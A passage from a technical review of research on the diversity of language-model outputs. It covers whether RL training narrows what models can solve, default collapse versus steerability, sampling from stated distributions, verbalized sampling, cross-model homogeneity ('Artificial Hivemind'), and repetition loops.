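$$\mathrm{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Imagine a test in which a base model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero:

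| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve nearly twice as many problems. GRPO can easily fail to improve the model on the harder half of these problems. At a success rate of 2%, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 85% of the time, which leaves nothing to reinforce.

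*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, reports this kind of reversal across several model families and training algorithms, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better than base models with few attempts but worse with many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, but that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger teacher.

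Jin and colleagues' figures show that the reversal depends on how the training is done. All their trained models in the table below beat the base model on a single attempt at every test. With 64 attempts, the results were mixed:

| Pass@64, in per cent | Base model | GRPO, four updates per batch | GRPO, one update per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
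| MATH500 | 95.6 | 90.8 | 96.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
| Minerva | 60.3 | 55.5 | 64.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.2 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| IFEval | 80.5 | 70.4 | 72.9 |

With four updates per batch, the base model was ahead on four of the seven tests. With one update, it was ahead only on IFEval, which measures a skill the mathematical training data did not cover. Some of the differences are tiny, since each AIME has only 30 problems, and the base model might still catch up if given more than 64 attempts. But the results in the table make it hard to argue that this kind of training must reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

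When $k$ is very large, a base model can get credit by guessing for a problem it cannot really solve. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Guessing is a much weaker explanation for success on programming tasks, where the code has to pass tests.

The two sides also mean different things by "new". A softmax never gives a token zero probability, so strictly speaking, every solution already has some probability under the base model. But if training raises a solution's probability from one in a billion to one in two, the model can now do something that users would almost never have seen it do before. It is more useful to ask whether training makes such rare solutions common.

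Several researchers claim that it can, if developers train differently. *ProRL* (2025), which Hao and colleagues cite, argues for prolonged training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems. A curriculum could plausibly help by introducing hard problems once the model succeeds often enough to learn from them. STEER had the best pass@1024 on both AIME tests among the training methods Hao and colleagues compared, but this doesn't show that it beat the base model. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) claims that a method that tries random changes to the weights achieves broader coverage than GRPO. Cui and colleagues take a middle position. They agree that there is a ceiling when entropy runs out, but they attribute it to the model's narrow output distribution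 rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* cites controlled pretraining experiments in which reinforcement learning mostly amplified behaviour already present in the pretraining data. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book based on runs with one or a few GPUs, has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". The runs whose figures are given above used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't show what much larger models gain from much longer training.

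*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (November 2026) argues that total entropy is the wrong quantity to watch, because it can fall when a model loses errors, redundant wording or valuable solutions. It proposes counting distinct kinds of correct solution, and calling their loss harmful only if the model also solves fewer problems when given many attempts or does worse on unfamiliar ones. By that standard, the four-update run above may be a case of harmful collapse, but pass@64 alone cannot confirm it. Researchers would also have to sort the run's correct answers by method and compare them with the base model's.

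## Whether the lost variety can still be drawn out

Most of the tests described so far repeat one prompt and count the different answers. They can't show whether a model has lost the missing answers or gives them only when asked. If an assistant always recommends *Middlemarch* by default but names other books when a reader asks for something short and recent, it hasn't lost the ability to recommend them.

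### Defaults and steerability

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) separately measured what they call default collapse, a narrowing of a model's unprompted answers, and steerability, its ability to take a stated perspective when told to. Their 2,953 questions concern everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

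For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, which makes twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on the first and RLHF on the second. The table shows the average results for fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on questions left out of training:

| Share of questions on which the model | Before training | After training towards one side | After recognition tuning |
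|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the trained side when the prompt names neither (default) | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take each side in turn (steerability) | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Picks the answer that matches a description of each side (recognition) | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the average covers training runs towards both ends. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 updates. The final results were about the same for questions on work and family, two topics left out of training.

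The model also failed the recognition test on most of the questions where steering failed. Its score of 11% suggests that it had often learned to pick the trained answer whatever the prompt asked about it, which is a simpler explanation than the model no longer knowing the opposing view. Random guessing would pass about 25% of the time, because both sides have to be right, while a model that always picks the trained answer would never pass.

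Its free-text answers support this. A judging model rated them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means the answer fully follows the instruction. When told to argue against the side it was trained to take, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 after. After training, it could still make the opposing case in its own words, although it almost never chose the opposing option from a list.

The results of recognition tuning, in the last column of the table, also suggest that the collapsed models still had much of the ability. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned them only on recognition questions, with no instructions to take a side. Steerability returned after a small number of updates, and most runs kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with the format. The tuning also had side effects. Afterwards,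 one of the twelve runs favoured its trained side on only 35% of questions, and another gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time.

A model can also have a narrow default without losing much steerability. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength (β). Steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 2, but fell below 25% at 0.05. With RLHF, a weaker penalty narrowed the default more, but in free text the loss of steerability depended more on the length of training than on the penalty.

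These models learned from a single one-sided signal, which is much cruder than the training of a commercial assistant. The experiments show that such training can damage steerability, but they don't measure the damage in deployed models.

### Training towards a chosen mix of views

The RLHF runs also tested what happens when raters disagree. With the weakest penalty, the models preferred the trained side on 92% of questions when all preference labels favoured it, and on 93% when a quarter of the labels favoured the other side, so a minority of that size had no visible effect. Even with a 55 to 45 split, the models preferred the trained side on 70% of questions.

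Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear. Training then adds a penalty for departing from that mix. If $p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)$ is the share of stance $s$ under the best ordinary policy and $q(s)$ is its target share, the new best policy gives it a share

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

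where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the weight of the new penalty. If ordinary training favours one view 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives about 10 to 1. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same view don't change.

A judging model rates the stance of each answer, and the penalty applies to the mix of stances across all relevant prompts. A model can meet the target by always giving one view on some questions and the opposite view on others, but this would not make its repeated answers to a single prompt more varied. In two preliminary runs, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, while a separate reward still pushed the model to one side of another dimension.

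### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A steerable model gives a different answer when the instruction changes, but some uses require varied answers to the same instruction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to produce one outcome per call from a stated distribution, and repeated each request 200 times. When asked to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same number in 94.3% of calls. It always returned A when the prompt called for A 70% of the time and B 30%, and always returned B when the percentages were swapped.

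At temperature zero, the gap between the log-probabilities of A and B was 14.75 nats (units of the natural logarithm). A temperature of $T$ divides the gap by $T$, so the temperature that gives a target ratio $r$ between the two options is

$$T=\frac{\text{gap}}{\ln r}=\frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)}\approx 17.4$$

The API allows a temperature of at most 2, which would still leave A about 1,600 times as likely as B. For an even split, $\ln r$ is zero, so no finite temperature is high enough.

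Even if the API allowed a temperature of 17.4, that setting would ruin the output, because it would raise the probability of every other token too. If the vocabulary had 100,000 other tokens, each with a log-probability 20 nats below A's, only about one draw in 22,000 would be A or B. Sampling settings can't fix this unless a program also restricts the choice to valid answers.

Written reasoning didn't help much either. In one test, the prompt told the model to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

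Jang and colleagues found that the model matched a target distribution far more closely when asked to describe it than when asked for single draws from it. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.52 for single draws and 0.03 when the model stated the probabilities or wrote a list of 20 outcomes. But the prompt had already stated the target, so the model needed to do little more than copy it.

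A test on 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center is more informative, because those prompts did not include the real results. Jang and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 people with different demographic profiles. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46. In a repeated test, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question. When the researchers instead asked once for the population's distribution, the error fell to 0.22, though 22% of the probability was still on the wrong options.

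Describing how opinions vary also beat simulating people by 0.34 to 0.49 on the 25 questions where the descriptions were worst. The model therefore has usable information about this variation that its individual answers don't reflect.

Post-training seems to widen this gap. In three model families, the average sampling error was 0.19 to 0.20 for base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their instruction-tuned versions. The two groups received different prompt formats, which could explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues therefore also kept the prompt fixed while gradually adding the weight changes from instruction tuning to a Qwen2.5 base model, and the error rose from 0.20 to 0.46.

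The problem is worse in some newer models than in others. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11% of the time and used 59 different numbers, where 200 truly random draws would produce about 87. Both models were accurate when they wrote lists.

Further training may also correct this weakness. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models to sample from stated distributions and tests 12 models on 12 families of distributions left out of training.

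### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who trace much of the narrowing to typicality bias, proposed a prompting method called verbalized sampling, which uses a model's ability to describe a range of possible answers. A user who wants the first line of a story asks for, say, five, with a probability for each. The user can then read all five or have a program draw one according to those probabilities.

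Asking a model for several answers at once changes which reply is likely. When asked for one line, the model may always give the same one, but it is very unlikely to answer a request for five with five identical lines. In Jang and colleagues' tests, lists of one coin flip nearly always gave the same result, with an error of 0.45. The error was zero when each list had two flips.

Zero error here means that the lists were balanced, not that they were random. Two real coin flips give one head and one tail only half the time. When Jang and colleagues requested ten lists of 20 outcomes, the items came in almost the same order each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.96. Repeating a request may therefore add little variety, so independent draws have to come from a program.

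On the Pew questions, verbalized sampling had an error of 0.23, about half that of the simulated people and statistically indistinguishable from the 0.22 for a plain description. For finding many different answers, however, the probabilities may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with simply asking for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of valid answers that each model found when it could give up to 100:

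| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| The same request with probabilities | 93.8 | 87.2 |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from asking for a list. The probabilities are useful when the user needs to know how common each answer should be, as in a survey.

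The method also has drawbacks. The model has to generate five stories for a user who needs one, and small models sometimes fail to follow the format. Qwen2.5-7B returned no usable distribution on 18 of the 100 Pew questions. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that methods designed to diversify a small set of answers start producing repeats long before a user doing a long search has seen enough. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, study an alternative called iterative sampling, in which the model gives one answer at a time with its earlier answers included in the input. This helps it avoid repeats, but the input grows with every answer.

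Some applications need a separate answer from each simulated person, so they can't use a list for the whole population. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the profile from call to call, which reduced the error on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also came closer to the real ones, so the change did more than add noise. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening phrases had almost no effect.

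### Training a model to have several modes

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different answers on request. Its method, MoDA, is a form of mode-conditioned reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes six answers, each after a short instruction that gives it a role number from 1 to 6. The numbers have no set meaning, so the model has to learn how the roles should differ. Each answer earns a reward for quality and, if it is good enough, a bonus for its distance from the nearest of the other five:

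$$d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos\theta_{ij}}{2}$$

Each answer's bonus depends on how much it differs from the nearest other answer, so two near-copies earn almost no bonus, however different the other four are. The quality threshold depends on how a reward model scored five answers from the untrained model. Penalties discourage excessive length and switching languages. A user who wants one ordinary answer leaves out the role number.

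The table compares MoDA with repeated samples from the original Qwen3-8B, both without written reasoning. Each test has its own quality scale:

| Test | Embedding distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench (open-ended requests) | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench (hypotheses to explain data) | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience (ideas for new papers) | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |

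On a fourth test, Infinite-Chat, the distance rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The quality figure for that test is accuracy on general benchmarks, so it doesn't show whether the varied answers were good.

Training contributed more than the role numbers did. MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than the untrained model's with the same role instructions. However, the training reward was also an embedding distance, so this score favours MoDA. A separate entailment score rose only from 0.43 to 0.48 on average.

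The distance between answers on Infinite-Chat reached 0.91 with written reasoning, which is surprisingly high for answers to the same prompt. Quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in that version, so some of the added variety probably came from poor or irrelevant answers.

In one example, the original model was asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The similarity suggests that the model was partly varying a phrase, and some of these books are doubtful answers to the question.

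With the role number left out, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Much of this came from TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 22% to 58%, while school arithmetic improved by only 2 points. Better handling of the answer format could explain part of this uneven gain. With written reasoning, the average rose by only 1 point. The comparisons cover two other training methods and a prompt that uses random strings, but not verbalized sampling, so they don't show that MoDA beats asking for a list.

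### What a prompt can reach

Changing the prompt can work where raising the temperature fails, because it produces a new output distribution instead of flattening the old one. Prompting can recover an answer if the trained model gives it a high probability under some prompt that a user could write. It can therefore widen the output of a steerable model whose default responses are narrow. It can also help when a model can describe a distribution but not sample from it, provided that a program draws the samples from that description.

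Prompting did not recover the opposing option in Dierking and colleagues' most heavily trained models, even though the models were told that the steering instruction overrode everything else. Recovering it took more training, but a little training on a different task was enough, so a prompt's failure is weak evidence that an answer has disappeared from the weights.

A prompt also can't supply what the model never learned, and *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges the same limit for MoDA, which adds no outside knowledge. It is less clear whether a prompt can recover solution methods that fade during reinforcement learning. Asking for a geometric solution might bring the method back in a model that has stopped using it, but the experiments on values, surveys and lists don't test this.

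## Whether different models give the same answers

A user who keeps getting the same suggestion from one assistant can also try another company's, but this helps only if the second model tends to answer differently. For models $A$ and $B$ and one prompt, the expected similarity of their answers is

$$S_{AB}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_A,\;y'\sim P_B}\,[k(y,y')]$$

where $k$ scores how similar two answers are.

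Similarity can be high even when the models aren't too alike, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and some vocabulary. Two strangers asked to name a fruit may well both say "apple". The best baseline is the similarity between different people's answers to the same prompt, but few researchers have collected such answers.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in detail. They selected 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT, such as one to write a motto for a social media page about success. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers computed the cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers.

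When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 between DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model, and 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page, which is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

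Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to one request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, about eight models had contributed to those 50. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in a critique titled *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, worked out the opposite extreme. If nothing distinguished the models, 50 answers drawn at random would come from

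$$25\left[1-\binom{1200}{50}\Big/\binom{1250}{50}\right]\approx 21.9$$

models on average. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody has measured what the figure would be for 25 sources that really do write differently.

### Metaphors about time

The study's best-known example is a chart of the models' answers when asked for a metaphor about time. The chart plots each answer's embedding in two dimensions, using principal component analysis to find the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Jiang and colleagues originally described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

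Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They also reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and embedding model, so answers that look close together on a two-dimensional chart may be far apart in the full embedding space. Three clustering methods all found more than two clusters.

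A more direct check used no embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each answer and record what it compared time to. An answer could contain several comparisons:

| Time compared to | 15 newer models | 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

One image thus dominated, with a long tail of rarer ones. In the newer models, much of the tail came from 132 answers that offered several metaphors, and five models produced most of those answers. Among the 617 answers that used only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of images was 1.86, compared with 2 for two equally common clusters. The original description was wrong, but it understated how strongly the answers agreed. Two answers drawn at random from the 43 original models would both mention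 a river about 81% of the time.

The example about time is also not typical. Schaeffer and colleagues chose twelve topics in advance, including love, food and the Internet. Individual models varied their answers less on time than on any other topic, and time was the third least varied topic when all the models' answers were pooled.

People might favour the river too, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. Models that had learned human habits perfectly would then often give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers to three prompts that were meant to come from people, but did not use them because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

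### A baseline for the same prompt

Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with those of randomly paired answers, which mostly responded to different requests. Such pairs score only 0.1 to 0.2, so almost any two relevant answers to one request will seem alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings for 50 requests and by having Claude Fable 5 label the ideas for 15 requests:

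| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, same model (Jiang and colleagues, min-p sampling) | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that some excess remains, because the pairs in the last row exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

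That ratio is of little use for judging agreement between companies, because the last row compares repeated answers from a single model. For different models, the closest comparison is between their averages, 0.71 to 0.82, and the medians for different ideas, 0.70 and 0.72. The least similar models are close to those medians, and the most similar are well above them. The comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians and the requests only partly overlap.

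The baseline also contains only models' answers. If all models write in a similar style, even their different ideas will look alike, and measuring this effect requires human answers for comparison.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made that comparison with OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and gave them to 23 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). With the same embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used, the average similarities were:

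| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different people | 0.657 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| One model, sampled twice | 0.857 |

Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque, where the reverse was true. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored above the human average for similarity. The other eight all involved one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. Switching to another model adds variety, but less than asking a different person would.

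This is better evidence of homogeneity across models than the original study provided, but some of the 0.093 difference may come from the models' shared tendency to write long, thorough answers. Their answers averaged 2,337 characters, compared with 585 for the human ones. When Davey and colleagues compared repeated answers from one model, cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between models and people, whether they measured it with a second embedding model or by counting shared character sequences. They did not report these checks for answers from different models. The study also left out proprietary models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

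### Whether prompting helps

Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce the similarity with min-p sampling, but it stayed high. They originally concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler doesn't rule out other remedies that don't change the weights. They add that a reanalysis of min-p's own human evaluations shows no advantage in diversity, so min-p's failure here is uninformative.

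They then tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on all twelve topics. One told the model to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and to choose a different approach. Another, which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers' embeddings from 44 to 120.

The gain in ideas was much smaller. Claude Fable 5 again labelled the core idea of each answer, and the effective number of ideas on a topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers that could not be classified roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the reworded prompts produced good metaphors.

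The rewordings also increased the variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models. The researchers measured those differences by averaging each model's embeddings and comparing the 15 averages. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of these averages rose only from 6.5 to 8.1, and the typical distance between them did not increase across the five rewordings. Models given the same instruction to be original may all move towards similar "original" answers.

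### What the revised paper changed

In October 2026, a month after the critique, Jiang and colleagues revised three of the disputed statements:

| Subject | Original wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | "two primary clusters" | "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| Randomly paired answers | "As a baseline" | "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline" |
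| Remedy | "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" | Training is "another crucial component of a broader, multifaceted approach" |

The researchers' revised wording reflects much of the criticism of how they interpreted their results. The similarity figures are unchanged, and the main text still describes "two primary visual clusters". The revision adds no human answers to the requests, and the researchers still conclude that the models show a pronounced hivemind effect.

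### Single words, creativity tests and emotions

One-word answers either match exactly or don't, so the objections to embeddings don't apply to them. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 prompts to 105 models from more than twenty labs, eight times per model. Each prompt had many valid one-word answers, such as a request to name a tree. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. At that rate, two answers drawn at random would both be "serendipity" about 21% of the time, far more often than if the models chose freely from a whole vocabulary.

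People have favourite words too, so they would also give the same answer some of the time. One-word requests give a model no context that might move it away from its default answer, so models may agree more on them than on most things people ask an assistant. Models do not all share the same default, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favoured different numbers in Jang and colleagues' random integer test.

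In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared a group of models with a group of people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers varied much less than the people's, even after the researchers controlled for similarities between models and for differences in how models and people structure their responses. The researchers caution that these results don't prove that models produce similar creative work in general.

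Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which compares models' ratings of social emotions with those of people from different cultures, the average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people. If the models had nothing in common except their resemblance to people, the correlation between two models would be roughly

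$$0.47\times 0.47\approx 0.22$$

The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that the models depart from human answers in similar ways. Noise in the human ratings could have lowered the 0.47, but resemblance to people alone would explain the result only if the true value were about 0.85.

### Factual claims and web search

Embeddings are especially unreliable for comparing facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, give the example of two sentences, one stating that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the other that he is not. One embedding model scored their similarity at 0.94, so Wright and colleagues counted claims instead.

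Researchers tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic. Another language model split the answers into almost 70 million short claims, and an inference classifier grouped claims that entailed each other. The diversity score is the effective number of claims per topic. To compare sources fairly, the researchers reduced the samples to the same estimated coverage, which is the share of a source's claims, weighted by frequency, that a sample captures.

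Newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones in three of the four families, with Qwen the exception. GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an effective number of 2,621, compared with 3,110 for the pages from the top 40 Google results for each topic. GPT-5's score is about 16% lower than the search score. Wright and colleagues describe GPT-5 as 18.6% less diverse because they divide the difference by GPT-5's score instead of the search score. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample covered too small a share of the available claims to show their full variety.

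Small models made more varied claims than large ones from the same family, and models with access to search results made more varied claims than models that relied only on their weights. In the researchers' regression, access to search results added about 660 to an average score of 940. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra claims, especially from small models, may be false.

Wright and colleagues also compared the claims of different families. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two:

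$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The divergence was high between all the families, and even higher between the models and web search. Asking several companies' models about a topic may therefore reveal more facts than asking one, even if the answers read alike. However, part of the divergence is expected, because even two samples from a single model overlap only partly when most claims are rare. The grouping of claims was also strict, so two versions of a fact with slightly different details could count as separate claims.

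### Whether models are becoming more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the 100 requests from the Hivemind study and the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects such as a shoe. They divided the models into nine groups by release date and compared each model only with models from other providers in the same group.

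On the Alternate Uses Task, the average embedding distance between models fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the Hivemind requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with a randomly chosen model representing each provider, and the trend was downward every time.

This makes it unlikely that a few unusual models caused the trend, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The Alternate Uses Task had only ten objects, and each model answered once per object. The researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses as one text, so if the lists became more alike in length or layout, the distance could shrink even if the uses stayed just as varied. Early models may also have made more mistakes, and different mistakes make answers less alike.

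The downward trend is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that newer models make more varied claims, because each model's answers can become more varied while different models' answers become more alike. For example, if one older model always recommends one novel and a second always recommends another, they never agree. If two newer models each pick at random from the same ten novels, they agree 10% of the time.

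Other evidence gives little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within their newer models, about as high as in the original study. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translated into a language, the more its repeated answers in that language exceeded the human level of similarity. This held when they excluded models that often replied in the wrong language, so incoherent output does not fully explain it.

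### Possible causes

Models can become alike without any contact between their developers. Suppose two base models trained on similar text both choose among three equally good metaphors, using them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Their answers match 46% of the time. If post-training then squares both models' probabilities and rescales them, as the typicality-bias formula predicts when α equals β, their answers match 65% of the time.

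Narrowing makes models agree less often when they start with different most common answers. If the second base model uses the metaphors 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, the same post-training lowers the share of matching answers from 37% to 31%. So narrowing alone is not enough to make models agree, and something must also give them the same most common answer.

Shared pretraining data could lead different models to the same answers, since developers use much of the same web text and that text contains human favourites such as the river. Models' factual claims may also reflect this shared data. Wright and colleagues found that for five of eight countries, models' claims reflected English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language version, and the reverse was true for none. But the researchers also asked their questions in English, which could produce the same pattern even if the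 training data did not favour English.

Synthetic data may also make models alike, because developers who train on answers from the same model may pass its preferred answers on to their own models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on reasoning examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Jiang and colleagues suggest synthetic data as a possible reason for the similarity between models from different countries. The high similarity scores between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are consistent with this, but shared web text or similar tuning could also explain them. Patel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same provider, but acknowledge that they could not account for one provider training on another's outputs.

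Similar tuning could also make different models' answers more alike, if raters everywhere prefer familiar text or if reward models share quirks. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from reward models and judging models. The scores matched the human averages less well among answers of similar quality. A reward model that scores one of several equally good answers well above the others could push training towards that answer. However, correlations tend to fall whenever answers span a narrower range of quality, so the weaker match doesn't prove that reward models are especially bad at scoring such answers. It also doesn't show that different companies' reward models give higher scores to the same answers.

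Davey and colleagues found that OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers than the other families, and speculated that these models' developers had tuned them less heavily. They did not test this. Like Jiang's and Patel's teams, they compared finished models whose data and tuning differed in many ways at once.

Researchers could separate the causes by fine-tuning several base models on answers from one teacher model, and copies of those base models each on answers from a different teacher. If synthetic data is the main cause, the models with a common teacher should become much more alike than the others. Comparing the base models before any tuning would show how much of the agreement came from pretraining.

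## Loops in long outputs and in repeated rewriting

A language model's output can also converge while the model is running. In a long output, a model sometimes starts repeating one sentence and continues until the program stops it. When a model repeatedly rewrites the same text, it can keep returning to the same few versions. In both cases, the model's latest output becomes part of its next input.

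### How a repetition reinforces itself

Along with top-p sampling, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* gave an early measurement of loops. The researchers had GPT-2 continue the openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times:

| How the program chose tokens | Texts that ended in a loop |
|---|---|
| Always the most probable token (greedy decoding) | 73.7% |
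| From the 40 most probable, at temperature 0.7 | 8.9% |
| From all tokens, at temperature 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.4% |
| Human writers, for comparison | 0.3% |

They also found that each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones.

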